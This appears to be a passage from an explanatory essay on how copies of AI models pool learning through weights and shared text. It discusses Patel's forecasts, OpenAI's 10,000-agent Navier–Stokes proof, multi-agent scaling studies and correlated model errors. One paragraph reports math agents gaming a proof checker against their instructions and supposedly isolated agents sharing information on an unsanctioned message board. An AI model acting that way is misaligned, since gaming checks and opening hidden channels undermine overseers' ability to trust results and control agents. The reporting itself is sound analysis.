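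He also expected diminishing returns to the number of agents. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Henrich's formula also has diminishing returns, but for a different reason. Patel's consultants would add little because they keep meeting the same situations, so giving them more varied work should help more than adding agents.

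A reader commented that an AI collective could learn faster than a person even if it needed a thousand times as much data, since tens of thousands of copies could gather it at once. Extra copies help least where experience is rare, and the reader gave winning a war as an exception because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

Working together on one problem is different from learning in many jobs. In *Noam Brown* (2026), a September interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel was surprised that 10,000 agents could collaborate without losing more efficiency. Brown said that splitting up the work does have a drawback, since no single agent has all the context.

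### From pooled experience to measurable research

By November 2026 Patel no longer thought that AI had to learn on the job before it could advance quickly. A year earlier he had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities could discover how to build human-level AI. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. He expects them to speed up progress so much that by 2030 AI will at least match the best human experts in every field.

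Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI had gone from failing school competitions to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in about two years. Mathematicians can check a proof, and AI developers can likewise measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. He also cites METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

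Measurable success also fills a gap in the collective-brain argument. The 2004 model assumes that learners can recognise the best performer, and many attempts are of little use if they can't. The January 2025 essay relied on profits and losses to identify the better firms, a slow and noisy method. Test scores make it possible to identify the best of a million attempts almost at once. This favours large populations of copies in AI research, even if they would gain much less in work where success is hard to judge.

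Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on choosing problems, a point Henrich also raised. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Developers mainly want methods that work, so trying one idea after another would help them even if it produced no new theory.

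Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because an AI can raise its score without becoming more capable in the way its developers intended. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel proposes measures he considers hard to argue with, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 texts could work out general relativity. He argues that better learning methods usually help across many tasks, as when the transformer, a design invented for translation, proved useful for generating text and images. These measures reduce the risk Wu describes, although people still had to choose them.

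Patel still complains about AI's ability to learn on the job. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and that AI remains worse than people at almost everything. He now expects automated research to fix this by making as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Erdil, who helped develop the January 2025 essay, expects slower progress. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

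## How AI copies pool what they learn, and what it has yielded

Patel's argument depends on copies sharing what they learn. Developers can combine the weight changes from different copies, train one model on another's outputs, or average separately trained models. They can also let the copies read each other's writing.

### Pooling through weights

Developers combine weight updates whenever they train a large model. They load identical copies onto many groups of chips and give each copy a different batch of text. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower every weight to predict its batch better. The training software averages these lists and uses the average to update every copy. The copies stay identical, and each benefits from text that only the others have processed.

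Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this pooling in lectures since 2023 to explain why digital intelligence might overtake ours. A sentence carries roughly a hundred bits of information, so people who learn by talking exchange very little. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange about a trillion numbers at every update, which is at least ten billion times as much. But most of those numbers add little. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight copies train separately for 500 steps between exchanges, and the result was as good as exchanging updates at every step.

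This method needs copies with the same design and nearly the same weights. It also needs something to score, such as the next word in a text or the answer to a sum. A copy that has spent a week working in an office has plenty of experience but often no clear score to learn from. Training on that experience can also damage older skills.

Distillation works even between models of different designs, because the student needs only the teacher's outputs. In 2015 Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small network to imitate a larger one at recognising handwritten digits, but left every 3 out of the student's training examples. After one simple correction, the student still recognised 98.6 per cent of 3s, because the teacher's outputs for the other digits had included how much each one resembled a 3.

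A student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes and quirks. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models shared a base model, as copies normally do.

Merging averages the weights of separately trained models, without joint training. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging several versions of an image classifier, each trained further with different settings, could beat the best single version. This works because the versions share a starting point. Two models trained from scratch may store the same skill in different places, and their average can be useless. Even with a shared starting point, versions trained on different skills may change the same weight in opposite directions, and the average then loses part of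 both skills.

### Pooling through text

Shared notes and messages work between any models that can read, and they take effect at once. But the sender has to put the lesson into words, and the reader needs room for it in its context. Notes may also not be enough to teach a skill, as in Patel's example of saxophone students who read instructions based on earlier students' mistakes and still can't play.

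Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved. The agents could share through a public bulletin board, private messages and a library of successful submissions (Import AI, 2026). Their instructions forbade attempts to bypass proof checking, yet the Import AI headline calls them "cheating math agents". A library that copies every submission that passes the check will spread tricks as efficiently as valid proofs. Agents may also find channels that nobody gave them. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had shared information on an unsanctioned message board.

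Most commercial systems that run several copies of a model use text to pool what the copies learn. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* lists Anthropic's Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of Claude, and Claude Code, which hands parts of a job to subagents. In the usual design, a coordinator splits up the task and collects the results. The subagents generally can't talk to each other, so one with unclear instructions must either stop to ask or guess.

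OpenAI chose a looser design, which its researcher Noam Brown explained in the September interview with Patel. According to a Chinese version of the interview (林, 2026, *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*), any agent can message any other at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context. OpenAI trains the agents to cooperate but lets them organise the work, and hierarchies with something like middle managers have emerged. OpenAI first sold a system of this kind with GPT-5.6, whose Ultra mode uses four agents by default.

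### When lessons reach the weights

What these agents learn from each other normally stays in text until the developer trains a new version. For example, Patel has used Grok Bot, a sponsor's product, to suggest edits and clips for his podcast, and it works from a file of his preferences, according to an advertisement in his *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In the same September discussion, Beren Millidge still described continual learning as unsolved.

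Some narrow products come closer. In September 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor said they were retraining its autocomplete model several times a day on records of which suggestions programmers accepted. These records come from a great many sessions, and each suggestion gets a quick yes or no.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected this approach to spread. Replying to Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of "on-the-job real world data". In the scenario, something more elegant replaces this "janky" method in mid-2027. Kokotajlo doesn't discuss copies in his reply, but each round could draw on the work of all the copies.

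Ryan Greenblatt argued in reply that models must either learn less from each experience than people do or need far more computing to learn as much. Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected developers soon to use 10²⁷ in one training run, over 3,000 times as much. If models could learn as much from each experience as people do, with a similar amount of computing, existing hardware would almost immediately produce a vastly superhuman AI.

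Copying makes both handicaps matter less, because a developer can pay for the learning once and deploy the result many times. Greenblatt expected this, together with much more data, to make AIs very capable before they matched the best people at learning on the job. Greenblatt thought fairly simple extra training would probably already work for Patel's podcast chores, but that nobody had made it an easy feature to use.

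### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known result from a large group of agents is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do, even when the only outside force is smooth. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

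OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a group with around 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI moved many of the agents over from other problems partway through. The group used about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and sent 2.7 million messages. That averages roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents evidently did most of their thinking alone.

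OpenAI first divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

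OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The successful group received this kind of help. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. It didn't explain in the announcement how often insights passed between groups or which ones mattered.

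This resembles the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, which first explored separately and then exchanged what they had found. But it is only one run, and OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the arrangement contributed. Brown would give the multi-agent system less than 10 per cent of the credit. He attributes the success mainly to a very capable general model that could keep working for a long time.

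Brown told Patel that "we don't have very good science" on groups of this size. OpenAI's published measurements stop at about 16 agents. On some tasks, four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, and 16 are slightly less efficient. Web searches divide up very well and mathematics fairly well, but Brown doubted that 10,000 agents would help much in writing a novel. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许 also reports Brown's point that machine-learning research has to wait for experiments, many of which must run one after another.

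The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions to produce unlimited speed. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to remove that flaw.

The agents may also have benefited from unpublished work, but this is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for most of a year. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and reports getting no answer.

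OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It also says the two teams' proofs differ significantly. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) finds no evidence that the drafts were used to train the model. If they were, retraining would have spread the pair's ideas to 10,000 agents without anyone intending it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use such tools on unpublished discoveries.

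OpenAI started the project on September 1 because it had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, but Willison suggests that hearing of an unpublished solution may now be enough to prompt millions of dollars' worth of AI work on a problem.

### Changing the size and shape of the group

Smaller experiments allow the comparisons that the Navier–Stokes run lacked. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, while holding tools, instructions and computing constant. It compared single agents with groups that worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves or combined the last two. Coordination raised performance by about 80 per cent on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, but lowered it by as much as 70 per cent on planning tasks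 in which each step depends on the one before. More capable models did better under every arrangement, which fits Brown's view of what deserves the credit.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developing apps together each used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. In larger groups, the number rose again because coordination took more tokens than dividing the work saved. These figures measure token use rather than speed, so a company in a hurry might still pay for a larger group.

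In 2024 Eleni Nisioti and colleagues tested the effect of connection more directly by having groups of language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups in which every agent always saw everyone's discoveries. Derex and Boyd had found much the same in human groups.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) concludes from the available experiments that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their help with harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. Naam also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew by only 60 per cent. Naam acknowledges that there are few experiments on groups, and extending their curves to a billion agents is guesswork. Still, the experiments give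 little support to the idea that ability keeps growing in step with the number of copies.

### How alike the copies are

The sameness that worried Henrich may be one reason for the shrinking gains. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests that have many good answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers fell into two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Models from different companies often produced very similar text, so the problem isn't limited to copies of a single model.

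Language models can make similar mistakes as well as use similar metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors.

A simple calculation shows how much this could reduce the benefit of choosing the best of many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that any two attempts have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are always equally good. A share ρ of the variance is then common to all the copies, so choosing the best attempt can exploit only the rest. The expected advantage of the best of N attempts over an average one is therefore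 √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the attempts were independent. The table gives this advantage in standard deviations.

| Attempts (N) | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.9, 10,000 copies do about as well as five or six independent solvers, and a million do about as well as ten. Going from 10,000 copies to a million raises the expected best result by only 0.32 standard deviations, so a model whose average attempt was better by that much could match the million copies with 10,000. Nobody has published the correlation among OpenAI's agents. The calculation also leaves out any gains from agents building on each other's partial results, which was presumably the purpose of their 2.7 million messages.

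Mixing different models is the obvious way to lower the correlation, but it can also lower the average. In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues found that combining several answers from the single best model into one often worked better than combining answers from a mixture of models, because the weaker models' answers hurt the result more than their variety helped. OpenAI's method of giving groups of the same strong model different versions of the problem avoids this problem, but it can't remove blind spots that all the groups share.
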